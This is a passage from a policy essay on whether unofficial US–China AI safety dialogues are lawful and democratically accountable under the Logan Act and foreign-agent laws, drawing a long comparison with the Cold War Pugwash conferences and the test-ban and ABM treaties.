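American delegates' custom of consulting officials before a dialogue therefore gives them some legal protection. A delegate who tells the State Department whom she will meet in Shanghai and what she will propose, and who hears no objection, has a good claim to authority. A vague courtesy call protects her less, since officials can acquiesce only in what they know about. A briefing after she returns comes too late to authorize that meeting, though it may help with the next one if officials learn what the group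 does and let it continue. Permission comes from the administration in office, so participants in a dialogue that began under one president would be wise to ask again under the next.

From 1934 to 1960 the State Department had a formal procedure for Americans who wanted to advise foreign governments on matters before the department. It has since given permission case by case, so an American who has permission to join the AI talks will probably have little written proof of it, perhaps only her own notes of a telephone call.

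### When a professor counts as an agent

Hemel and Posner read the Act's phrase "correspondence or intercourse" as two-way communication, so they would exempt the 2015 open letter in which 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders that a later president or Congress could undo a nuclear agreement. The Justice Department also exempts open letters, editorials and speeches, unless the circumstances suggest an attempt to start an exchange. But it thinks that a single private letter to a foreign official can "commence" a correspondence even if the official never answers. A round-table discussion in Munich is plainly two-way on either view.

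It is less clear whether the Munich discussion is with a foreign government. Hemel and Posner would count only officials and people clearly acting on a government's behalf. They include an envoy but not a BBC reporter, even though the state owns the BBC. On that reasoning, a professor at Tsinghua University is not an agent of the Chinese government just because the state runs her university. Tedford likewise places "track-two" contacts between private persons outside the Act.

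But some Chinese delegates not only draw a state salary but also read out prepared statements that follow the Party line. A professor whose ministry has told her what to say is acting on its behalf, and a court could well call her an agent. She may be speaking for herself at dinner later that day, but the American sitting next to her would have trouble telling the difference.

The Act also covers indirect communication, so whether a foreign professor is an agent of her government matters less than it first appears. The Justice Department requires only that the citizen direct the message at a foreign government or official, by whatever route. An American who explains an idea to the professor because she might find it interesting has not done this. If he asks her to take a proposal to the foreign ministry, he has, even if she is not an agent.

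In 1917, soon after the United States entered the First World War, the State Department said it would not use the Logan Act against people who attended unofficial meetings where "peace in the abstract was to be discussed". But it refused passports for a socialist conference in Stockholm, saying that hostile governments had given some delegates a "quasi-official status". An American official who wanted to obstruct an AI dialogue could make much the same argument about its Chinese participants, although the United States and China are not at war.

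### Intent, and what counts as a dispute

Supporters of the bill said intent was the essence of the offense. Representative Robert Harper gave the example of Talleyrand inviting him to supper in Paris and asking his opinion of relations between France and the United States. Harper said he would call French policy unwise and explain why, and that this would break no law because he would not intend to meddle in those relations.

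In a 1915 memorandum, Charles Warren, an assistant attorney general, proposed a firmer test, which Hemel and Posner adopt. Under this test, a citizen has the required intent only if influencing the foreign government or defeating a US measure is the "natural and probable result" of the communication. Most private citizens have nothing to offer a foreign government and little chance of swaying it, so the Act does not reach them.

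Under Warren's test, a delegate to unofficial talks faces more legal risk the more important she is. A graduate student can safely discuss export controls with a vice minister, but a former undersecretary of defense whom Beijing expects to return to office has to be more careful. Organizers who tell donors that their dialogue shapes Chinese policy are also creating evidence of intent that prosecutors could use.

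The citizen must also be trying to influence the foreign government over a dispute with the United States, or to defeat a US measure. Warren thought that "disputes or controversies" included every question under official negotiation or correspondence between the two governments. The Justice Department broadly agreed in 2020, and added that even friendly negotiations can involve competing interests. Hemel and Posner prefer a reading from the Kennedy administration that requires the two governments to hold conflicting positions, so tension alone is not enough.

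US controls on chip exports count as a dispute on either reading. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that Beijing protested against American restrictions at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment says China sent foreign policy experts to those talks who wanted the controls lifted. The controls are also a "measure", since they are binding rules, unlike an official's statement of opinion.

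Whether the Act applies still depends on which government the American is trying to influence. The participants in the digital economy dialogue who asked Washington in 2025 to narrow its chip controls were trying to change US policy, which the Act does not forbid. Hemel and Posner likewise consider Jane Fonda's 1972 visit to Hanoi lawful if she meant to influence American opinion.

Helping Beijing bargain would be much riskier. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Anyone may argue this in print, but an American who privately advised the Chinese foreign ministry to refuse any pact without that concession would be trying to influence Beijing's conduct in an ongoing dispute.

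In 1802 several prominent American lawyers wrote opinions that Spain then used to resist US claims over captured ships. James Madison, the secretary of state, believed the lawyers had broken the Logan Act, and a Senate committee agreed, but the government never prosecuted them.

The Act could more plausibly apply to unofficial talks on AI safety now that the American and Chinese governments have an official dialogue on the subject. Before that, an American could hardly have interfered in their negotiations on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the official talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. On Warren's broad reading, the official dialogue, which the unofficial groups had long wanted, makes AI safety a possible "dispute". On Hemel and Posner's reading, a shared aim is not a dispute, at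 least until the two governments make conflicting demands.

### The four cases and a fifth

The four hypothetical cases have different results under the Logan Act than they did under the test of democratic authorization. The table adds a fifth case, in which an American advises Beijing to wait for the next US election.

| Case | Authority of the United States | Contact with a foreign government | Intent to influence it over a dispute, or to defeat a US measure | Likely result |
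|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper in Beijing | None | No, if the audience is academic | No | Lawful |
| Joint recommendation to both governments | None | Not by publishing it; yes if signatories present it to Chinese officials | Probably not | Almost certainly lawful |
| Retired official's message | Yes, if the official who asked him could give it | Probably, through the Chinese delegates | Possibly | Lawful if the authority is real |
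| Company's promise to delay a model | None | Probably not | Probably not | Probably lawful |
| Advice to wait for the next US election | None | Yes | Yes | Close to an offense, and perhaps over the line |

The joint recommendation carries the least legal risk as a published text. After their Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the IDAIS scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and any American who did so was communicating with a foreign government. Asking both governments to require safety tests still does not take a side in a dispute. The same request would look more like taking Beijing's side if Washington were resisting a testing treaty that Beijing had proposed.

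The retired official has the best legal position in principle, because a serving official asked him to speak, but he depends on that official to admit it. If the White House disowns the message, the Justice Department, part of the same executive branch, decides whether to believe him. His authorization may also be invalid if the serving official was working against the president's policy, since the department holds that diplomatic authority belongs to the president and his subordinates.

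The company's head of policy makes her offer to the managers of two laboratories, who are not officials. In 1953 President Eisenhower said that Senator Joseph McCarthy had not broken the Logan Act by urging Greek shipowners, also private parties, to boycott communist China. Her case is weaker if a ministry runs the laboratories, if she expects the managers to take the offer to one, or if she means the pact to frustrate US policy. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, President Trump's 2026 executive order set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on model risks. A private pact to get around that framework might count as an attempt to defeat a US measure. Otherwise, competition law is probably a bigger risk to her than the Logan Act, because rival firms would be agreeing to hold back a product.

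In the fifth case, the two governments are negotiating how quickly each must report serious AI accidents, and Washington wants a one-day deadline. During the next US presidential campaign, a former official who advises the challenger takes a Chinese vice minister aside at a dialogue and urges him to hold out until after the election, because a new president would settle for a week. The adviser has no authority, is speaking privately to a foreign officer, and wants Beijing to reject an American demand. If his candidate is likely to win, he also has something to offer, so his advice could well satisfy Warren's test.

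As a candidate in 1968, Richard Nixon urged South Vietnam to stay away from peace talks. Hemel and Posner call this "the paradigmatic Logan Act violation". They think a former president would also clearly break the Act if he urged foreign governments to retaliate against a US policy and plausibly promised that his party would reward them once back in power. More recently, critics raised the Act over John Kerry's meetings with Iran's foreign minister after Kerry left office.

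Small changes would make the adviser's conduct lawful. If the vice minister asked who was likely to win and the adviser gave an honest forecast, the adviser would be in the same position as Harper at supper with Talleyrand. The adviser could also say on television that Beijing should wait, because the Justice Department does not treat public advocacy as correspondence with a foreign government.

### Whether the Act would survive in court

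A defendant could argue that the Act is unconstitutional because it doesn't make clear to ordinary people what it forbids, and might well win. In *Waldron v. British Petroleum* (1964), the only case to consider the question directly, a federal judge in New York doubted that the words "defeat" and "measures" were clear enough, though he decided the case on other grounds. He rejected the argument that long disuse had repealed the Act.

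The second objection concerns free speech. The Act punishes people for what they say to foreign governments, so a court would probably require the government to show that the restriction is necessary to serve a compelling interest. The Congressional Research Service doubts that anyone could now defend jailing someone like Flournoy for a newspaper article. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the view that the Act is probably too vague and unlikely to survive modern limits on laws that restrict speech based on its content.

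The Justice Department maintains that the Logan Act is constitutional. It relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting foreign terrorist groups, even with expert advice. The department argues that Americans remain free to say anything to the public, and that the Logan Act limits only what they say to foreign governments for certain purposes. But the Congressional Research Service points out that Congress and the executive had made detailed findings about the harm of helping terrorists and have made none about private diplomacy, and that the Logan Act seems to restrict broader categories of speech. The department was also less confident in 1978, when one of its task forces supported repealing the Act and called it "quite possibly unconstitutional".

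Tedford defends the Act against the charge of vagueness but leaves open whether it covers too much speech. He argues that courts may read an imprecise law narrowly, and that the intent requirement keeps people from breaking this one by accident. From the debates of 1798 and 1799, he concludes that Congress meant to stop communications with the character of a negotiation, during a dispute that the government was itself negotiating. He thinks the Act is unclear only about whether Congress or the executive must give the authority, and that courts can resolve this in the defendant's favor by accepting permission from either.

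Tedford's reading would make nearly all track two talks legally safe, but the bill's history does not fully support it. Opponents complained that the word "negotiation" was missing from the bill. Supporters deliberately kept the broader word "correspondence." Tedford's notes record their argument that the real business gets done in conversation at dinners and parties, and organizers of track two talks value their dinners for much the same reason.

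Prosecutors have five years to bring a charge, so they can no longer charge anyone for what they said in the first two years of the Brookings dialogue. For most delegates, the practical danger is that a politician will accuse them of breaking the law. The politician doesn't have to prove any element of the offense, but the delegate may have to hire a lawyer or explain herself to her employer.

### Who the law leaves out

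The Act binds only US citizens, wherever they live. A Canadian who runs an institute in California need not obey it, unless he helps an American to break it. Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work in Beijing, so several of the founders and signatories of IDAIS may fall outside the Act, and it may cover some signatories of a statement but not others. The published lists give titles and institutions, which do not establish citizenship.

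The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who act inside the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the attorney general and disclose whom they represent. An American who is persuaded by what she hears in Shanghai and tells Congress so does not have to register. If a Chinese ministry asks her to lobby for looser chip controls and she agrees, she may have to register, even if nobody pays her. FARA exempts genuine academic and scientific work, but not political advocacy by academics.

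A separate criminal law requires most people who act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control to notify the attorney general first. Prosecutors have recently charged several people with acting as Chinese agents. *US citizen and journalist charged with acting as Chinese agent* (Magnier, 2026) reported that court documents accused an American journalist of working at the "direction and control" of Chinese officials for at least seven years.

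The case closest to the unofficial talks came on 1 December 2026, when a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen with acting as an unregistered agent from about 2022. The Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) alleges that she used a Beijing think tank as cover while she met current and former US officials and gathered information for Chinese intelligence. An indictment is only an accusation, and the announcement accuses none of the officials she met. But much unofficial diplomacy begins with a visit from a think-tank scholar, so former officials may now be warier of such visits.

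These charges came when the Justice Department was less interested in registration itself. The law firm Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) reports that the department played down FARA enforcement in 2025 and disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force. An American who openly carries a Chinese ministry's request to Congress, and does no spying, may therefore face little risk of prosecution, whatever the statute requires.

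Britain started its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme in July 2025. People must register if a foreign power directs them to try to influence British politics, for example by lobbying ministers or members of Parliament. A stricter tier covers almost any activity directed by certain named states, which at the start were Russia and Iran but not China. A British scientist who briefs a minister on the London statement because she believes in it does not need to register, but she would if a Chinese ministry had told her to do it.

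### Legal talks without democratic authority

The Logan Act protects the president's control of diplomacy, and the Justice Department reads it as requiring authority that only the executive branch can give. If a House committee asked a group of scientists to explore a testing agreement with Beijing, the scientists might still lack "authority of the United States", even though voters elected every member of the committee. A White House aide, however, can authorize a private messenger without telling Congress or the public. This permission protects the messenger from the Act, but because it is private, voters cannot hold him to account.

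The company's promise is the clearest example of the accountability gap, since its head of policy probably breaks no law by making it and no elected body has to consent. Registration laws would not close the gap, because they apply to people who act for a foreign government, and she acts for an American firm. The law on private diplomacy does not require her to tell voters what she agreed to.

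## What the Pugwash conferences show

People who defend the AI talks often cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. Those scientists were unelected too, and a senator threatened their first patron with the Logan Act. They kept meeting, and the US Senate approved two treaties on subjects they had discussed. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it for its first 16 years. Whether this record helps the case for the AI talks depends on how much the scientists contributed to the treaties and how much say elected politicians had over the result.

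### From a manifesto to a fishing village

In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific exploded with far more force than its designers expected. Fallout, the radioactive debris from such explosions, sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. British officials denied that fallout endangered health, and some physicists decided to contradict them. In London on 9 July 1955, Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto that he, Einstein and nine other scholars had signed. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" about the danger, as Kraft and Sachse recount in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020).

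Russell and his colleagues planned to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez Crisis of 1956 made travel there too uncertain. They instead accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist with interests in steel, coal and railways, to pay for everything if they met at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Officially, 22 scientists from ten countries gathered there in July 1957. *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* (2023) points out that a 23rd man, the left-leaning physicist Eric Burhop, also attended. Russell and Rotblat agreed to leave him out of the count so that the meeting would look more centrist.

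The scientists set up a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat, another British physicist, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and a Soviet physicist. It chose the subjects and venues and invited the guests, often on a colleague's recommendation. The committee wanted to influence governments, put scientists in touch with one another and educate the public. IDAIS began in much the same way, with a few eminent founders and invited guests meeting at a country house.

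### The delegates from Moscow and Beijing

Moscow gave its delegates to the second Pugwash conference, held in Canada in 1958, twelve pages of directives (Lüscher 2020, *Party, Peers, Publicity*). They were to mention the Soviet satellites launched the previous autumn, call for an end to nuclear tests, and blame weapons for the dangers of radiation while presenting civilian reactors as safe. Vladimir Pavlichenko, a KGB officer who served as their translator, sat in on the meetings. At the third conference, in Austria, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, read out a telegram from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Some Western scientists took it as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated government policy. Topchiev told his superiors in Moscow that he had persuaded these Western scientists that the telegram instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists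 had, though he had reason to report this whether or not it was true.

Ideas from the conferences did sometimes reach political leaders, though. At the 1958 meeting in Canada, the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Topchiev and the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear program took the idea to Khrushchev that June, and the Party leadership approved it on 17 June, about three months after Szilard suggested it. The meeting didn't happen that year. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this pattern the "paradox of state strength". Scientists in a centralized dictatorship could reach their leaders more easily than Western scientists could, but were less free to disagree with them. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had far less access to power in London and Washington than Topchiev had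 in Moscow.

Chinese scientists attended some of the early conferences. Beijing regarded Pugwash as a form of "People's Diplomacy" that could improve the country's image, and its officials vetted and briefed the delegates beforehand, according to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. The extent of China's participation depended on its quarrel with the Soviet Union and on the progress of its own bomb. The Western organizers of the AI talks therefore face an old problem, which is that the other side's participants are more closely tied to their government. The Pugwash committee openly accepted this imbalance because a Soviet colleague's closeness to the Kremlin made talking to him useful.

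### The scientists and their patron

Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. His assistant Betty Royon and her secretaries took minutes through the night and typed nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference alone (Sachse, 2020, *Patronage Impossible*). The scientists met without his help at Baden, Austria, in the summer of 1959, and Rotblat judged that meeting less effective because nobody had organized it properly. They returned to Eaton's lodge that August.

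Eaton told a television audience in 1958 that American surveillance was more extensive than Hitler's had been, and he called for the dismissal of the secretary of state. In May 1960 Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. When he left Paris a few days later, he kept his aircraft waiting to chat with the Eatons in front of the press. Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize that summer. He called the scientists' meetings his own, and reporters seldom distinguished them from the other gatherings he held at the same lodge.

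Eaton also tried to influence what the scientists said. In September 1959 he sent the committee a telegram asking for an immediate statement in support of Khrushchev's plan for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch refused, replying that the conferences could bring scientists together only if they avoided statements that seemed to favor one side. The following spring, Russell's wife, Edith, complained that the published proceedings, which Eaton's office had prepared, described him as the movement's founder.

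The break with Eaton came in the autumn of 1960, during the presidential election campaign. A news agency quoted him as saying that "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow because the State Department would not let Chinese physicists into the United States. The committee had nine members by then, and its three Americans wrote to the newspapers that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor set their agenda. He could attend in future as a guest, but they would take no more of his money.

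Independence from Eaton left Pugwash short of money. The EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an unsigned wiki entry, quotes a later reviewer who thought Pugwash was almost constantly in danger of insolvency. During the 1960s each host country's national science academy paid for the conference held there. In the Soviet bloc these academies belonged to the state, so the scientists had replaced a millionaire's money with money from governments. For the Moscow conference, the committee agreed to replace Royon as secretary with Pavlichenko, the KGB man.

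The funders of the present AI talks are much quieter than Eaton. That is mostly to their credit, but Eaton was so indiscreet that the scientists always knew what he wanted and could refuse it. A donor who funds one subject and not another can influence the talks without making any request.

### Senators investigate

In the early summer of 1960, while Eaton was touring Eastern Europe, Thomas Dodd threatened him with the Logan Act. Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, was a leader of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which looked for communist subversion. Eaton replied while accepting an honorary doctorate at Prague University. Critics had already invoked the Act against him over his 1958 visit to Khrushchev, and he does not seem to have worried about it. As Sachse points out, he could not have had a passport without the State Department's consent.

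In May 1961 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee published a staff analysis, *The Pugwash Conferences*, which claimed that communists had exploited the meetings. The staff devoted twelve pages to Eaton, whom they accused of "strong and unconcealed sympathy for Soviet policies", and blamed Russell for the conferences' anti-American tone. They were gentler with the American scientists, some of whom were by then advising President Kennedy. A sequel followed in 1964. Prosecutors never charged any of the scientists under the Logan Act, and the conferences continued, including one in Stowe, Vermont, four months after the first analysis.

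The subcommittee was right that Soviet delegates carried Party directives and that Moscow hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. Formally, the subcommittee was the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, since elected senators could demand answers and punish people who refused to give them. But the senators mostly asked about the participants' loyalty and seldom about the merits of their proposals.

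Political attacks in the United States made the conferences less open. In the summer of 1960 several Americans withdrew from the planned Moscow meeting because they feared such attacks, and the committee had to postpone it. Jerome Wiesner, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who would soon be Kennedy's science adviser, argued for as little publicity as possible. He and others wanted the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling to stay away because Pauling was in trouble with Dodd's subcommittee for refusing to name people who had helped with his petition against nuclear tests. Rabinowitch had already written privately that the small meetings could do without "Powells, Paulings, or even Harrison Browns", meaning scientists who cared more about their convictions than about the trust of governments. Under a policy it called "private but not secret", the committee sent the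 proceedings to past participants and heads of state but gave the press nothing.

So pressure from elected politicians made the Pugwash talks more discreet and filled them with people officials already trusted. A congressional committee that investigated the AI dialogues might well get the same result, especially if it began by asking who is soft on China.

### The argument over inspections

The strongest claim for Pugwash concerns the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The negotiations began in 1958 and stalled for years over a technical problem. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect far from the site, but an explosion deep underground may leave only a tremor, and seismologists at the time often could not tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Moscow regarded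 the inspectors as spies.

Washington and Moscow disagreed about the number of inspection visits. Washington at one point asked for 20 a year and came down to between eight and ten. Moscow offered three at most, and withdrew the offer late in 1961. Both more visits and better instruments would improve the chance of finding a secret test. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 suspicious tremors in a year and one of them is a test. Inspectors who pick three sites at random have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and ten visits raise the chance to 10 percent. If better instruments can show that 80 of the tremors are earthquakes, three visits to the remaining 20 sites have a 15 percent chance. Real inspectors would not choose at random, but good seismic data from inside the country could still make up for a small number of foreign visits.

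### The black boxes

At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists jointly proposed that each country install sealed, automatic seismic stations on its own territory and regularly hand over the recordings to an international body. The seals would show whether anybody had tampered with the equipment. Because the stations needed no staff, no foreigners would live near Soviet military sites. People soon called the stations "black boxes". A US government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner had already suggested unmanned stations in 1959, but the London proposal had Soviet signatures as well as American ones.

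Within months the idea reached Khrushchev, who wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, weeks after the Cuban Missile Crisis, offering three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. He said he was offering the inspections because the Americans had told him that the Senate would not ratify a treaty without some. The Senate was thus affecting the negotiations before there was a treaty to vote on.

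Kennedy welcomed the letter, but his government thought three stations too few and would not accept them as a replacement for visits. He also had to correct Khrushchev's belief that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Wiesner had discussed the number of inspections that autumn with Evgenii Fedorov, a Soviet scientist he knew through Pugwash, and some American accounts blame that conversation for part of the confusion. Khrushchev felt that he had persuaded his colleagues to make a concession and the Americans had then cheated him. Wiesner held office by then, so this was not a failure of track two, but it shows how an informal talk between friends can do damage when one mistakes a personal suggestion for an offer.

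The talks failed again early in 1963. In July Khrushchev accepted a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Negotiators in Moscow finished it in less than two weeks. It requires no black boxes or inspections, because governments could already detect tests in those three places from outside the testing country. The black boxes, the best-documented proposal to come out of Pugwash, addressed the problem of verifying a ban on underground tests, which the two governments decided to set aside.

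The Senate then debated the treaty in public. The physicist Edward Teller testified against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous program of underground tests. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, more than the two-thirds required. Dodd, who had threatened the scientists' patron, voted in favor. In May he had joined Hubert Humphrey and 32 other senators in a resolution that called for much the same ban, so he had a better claim than most of the scientists to have shaped the treaty.

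The United States acted on the bargain with the Joint Chiefs, carrying out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. A treaty banning all tests, with a worldwide monitoring network that includes seismic stations, was not adopted until 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999, with 51 senators voting against and 48 for.

### The treaty on missile defenses

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a simpler case because the scientists were promoting an argument. Missile defenses can speed up an arms race, even though they sound harmless. Suppose a government wants to be sure that 200 of its warheads would get through after an enemy attack. If the enemy builds a defense that stops half of them, the government needs 400. The enemy will then want more defenses and more warheads of its own.

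Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented this reasoning at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964. Soviet participants were unconvinced at first because defending one's cities seemed plainly moral. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still held that view when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same case to him in 1967. By 1972 the Soviet leaders had changed their minds, and that year's treaty limited each country to two defensive sites. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2.

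Evangelista partly credits that change to the Soviet scientists who took part in Pugwash. This is easier to believe than the claim about 1963, because the idea is in the treaty and had to overcome official Soviet opinion. But the change may also have come about because McNamara was making the same argument as a serving official, or because missile defenses were expensive and did not work very well. Americans also debated the idea fiercely in public. In August 1969 the Senate tied on an amendment to stop the American system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote to save it. By the time of the treaty, senators had been hearing physicists on both sides for years.

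### How much credit the scientists deserve

Historians who have studied the archives are cautious about how much Pugwash influenced governments. Kraft and colleagues think that it arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may have influenced policy directly. Sachse is more definite about the 1963 test ban. She argues that contacts between Soviet scientists and Kennedy's advisers, such as Fedorov and Wiesner's, helped keep efforts for a ban alive through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Wiesner and Walt Rostow, another future adviser, had attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, a few weeks before Kennedy took office.

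The Pugwash scientists were not the only private go-betweens. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, dealt directly with Kennedy and Khrushchev and carried messages between them from October 1962 until August 1963. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, though favorable to the scientists, describes the treaty as "hastily arranged" after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two leaders had just come close to nuclear war and did not need much persuading to agree to it.

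Philanthropists tend to cite a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson. An unsigned entry on the EA Forum, a website popular with donors interested in AI risk, summarizes it as finding relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key part in the treaties of 1963 and 1972. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists the review on its *History of Philanthropy* page among work it supported through a grant to the Urban Institute, a Washington research center. Under its former name, it also recommended Good Ventures' grants to the Safe AI Forum. As a backer of unofficial talks, it has good reason to want to know whether they work, and would probably prefer to hear that they do.

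In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Karnofsky (2019), who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, called Pugwash an impressive potential case of impact. He acknowledged that he had not seen a highly detailed case, since Rubinson had surveyed existing books rather than investigating the events afresh.

In a 2011 article on scientists and the test ban, Rubinson argued that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and to make a complete ban impossible. This is consistent with the view that they helped to bring about the partial ban. But people who wanted all testing to end might reasonably ask whether these experts, by working out what governments would accept, had settled for less on the public's behalf.

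Ruth Adams, who was involved with Pugwash from the beginning, understood the objection. In a 1995 interview in *Reflections 1957-2003*, she was asked for encounters that had influenced policy and replied that this was the wrong way to put the question. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, she says that the group always tried to work through official negotiators. She also says that arms control did not repudiate nuclear weapons but made them "more acceptable because they could be controlled a bit". Some critics of the AI industry would say the same of agreements on testing and incident reporting.

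Better evidence may never appear, because many of the government papers are still classified and the committee's leaders preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone. Kraft and Sachse list the resulting gaps among the main obstacles to writing the history. Historians have had more than sixty years to study Pugwash, unlike the AI dialogues, and they still disagree about its most famous achievement. Claims that a dialogue changed AI policy within a year or two deserve at least as much doubt.

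### Kissinger's errand

In 1967 the US government used the Pugwash network for a different purpose, as a channel to North Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and a consultant to the State Department, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris that June. There he learned that two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovitch, a biologist active in Pugwash, and his friend Raymond Aubrac, could get a message to Hanoi. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, had once stayed at Aubrac's house. Kissinger told Washington, and the resulting operation was code-named PENNSYLVANIA.

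The Frenchmen, Marcovitch and Aubrac, saw Ho and his prime minister in Hanoi in late July. On 25 August, with President Johnson's approval, they passed on an American offer to stop bombing North Vietnam if this led promptly to productive discussions, on the understanding that Hanoi would not take advantage of the pause. American aircraft had bombed Hanoi heavily only days before. The North Vietnamese saw the offer as an ultimatum and would not let the two men return. For several more weeks Marcovitch and Aubrac carried notes between Kissinger and Hanoi's representative in Paris, until 20 October, when he refused to see them.

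Kissinger's exchange resembles the hypothetical case of the retired official who carries a message to Singapore, with the same strengths and faults. Kissinger had better authorization than any scientist at Pugwash, because he acted for an elected president who followed the exchange closely and approved the wording. Voters knew nothing about the exchange. They learned the substance of the offer on 29 September, when Johnson made nearly the same one in a speech in San Antonio without saying that he had already tried it privately.

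The episode is also weak evidence for the value of the Pugwash conferences themselves. They gave Kissinger an introduction, and everything afterward depended on governments. Scientists cite PENNSYLVANIA as part of their tradition, but those involved were useful because of whom they knew. Hanoi's suspicion was reasonable, since receiving a message through friends did not explain why the bombing continued.

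### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The easiest democratic defense of Pugwash is that elected legislators voted on the agreements it may have influenced. If the scientists had introduced something foolish into the test ban treaty, senators could have rejected the treaty or attached conditions. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a 1961 law forbids the executive to commit the country to significant limits on its armaments except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. In 1972 President Nixon accordingly sent the treaty on missile defenses to the Senate and a temporary agreement on offensive missiles to both houses. Congress approved the temporary agreement but demanded that any future treaty not leave the United States with fewer forces than the Soviet Union.

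Neither requirement applies to the present understandings on AI. The dialogue and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 commit neither side to limit any weapon. The closest parallel from 1963 is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up that June by a memorandum that never went to the Senate. Few people have complained about the hotline. But a promise to test civilian models in a certain way, or to delay their release, would also fall outside the 1961 law unless somebody could show that the models were armaments. Such a promise could affect far more people than the hotline, and it might be made only in a joint announcement. A binding limit on AI in weapons, such as one based on the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement, would be more likely to reach Congress.

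Who owns the technology matters as much as the law. In 1963 everyone who could have broken the test ban worked for a government. The Pugwash physicists could propose a sealed seismograph, but only Khrushchev could let one into Siberia, so they had to persuade a government before their ideas could have any effect. Companies build AI, so a manager who hears a good idea for testing models at a private dialogue in Shanghai may be able to adopt it the following week, and so may a competitor at the same table. Neither needs the official consent that protected the public from the scientists' mistakes in 1962.

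Private ownership of AI laboratories can also bring legislatures in. Kennedy could stop American tests by ordering his own officials to do so, but a president who wants to bind private laboratories for long will usually need a statute. The London signatories of IDAIS asked for binding law of this kind when they called for a legal compact in place of voluntary promises. If governments follow their advice, the AI talks could end up with more legislative scrutiny than the test ban had, because lawmakers would write the rules as well as approve the agreement. The Pugwash analogy is therefore least reassuring for voluntary arrangements among companies, which are the quickest to make.

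Outsiders would also find it harder to check compliance with an AI agreement than with the 1963 test ban. Any country with good instruments could detect an atmospheric test, so senators did not have to trust the Soviet Union or the scientists who had met its delegates. Nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI system that a company trains and uses inside its own buildings, which is why the IDAIS signatories keep asking for research on verification. Until such methods exist, officials will depend more on the judgment of the specialists who advise them. In 1963 senators heard Teller attack the treaty and other physicists defend it before they voted. Congress would hear no such debate about an understanding between two presidents, or between a few companies, unless one of its committees decided to hold a hearing.

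## When unofficial talks get around elected governments

In 1962 the Pugwash scientists were working on a problem that Washington and Moscow were already negotiating over. Unofficial talks also continue when governments are not talking, and their defenders see this as one of their main advantages. Whether this is good for democracy depends on why the governments are not talking. The other country may have broken off contact against the home government's wishes, or officials at home may lack the time or knowledge to take part. An elected government may also have decided not to talk, or a law may forbid the contact.

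### Broken channels and busy officials

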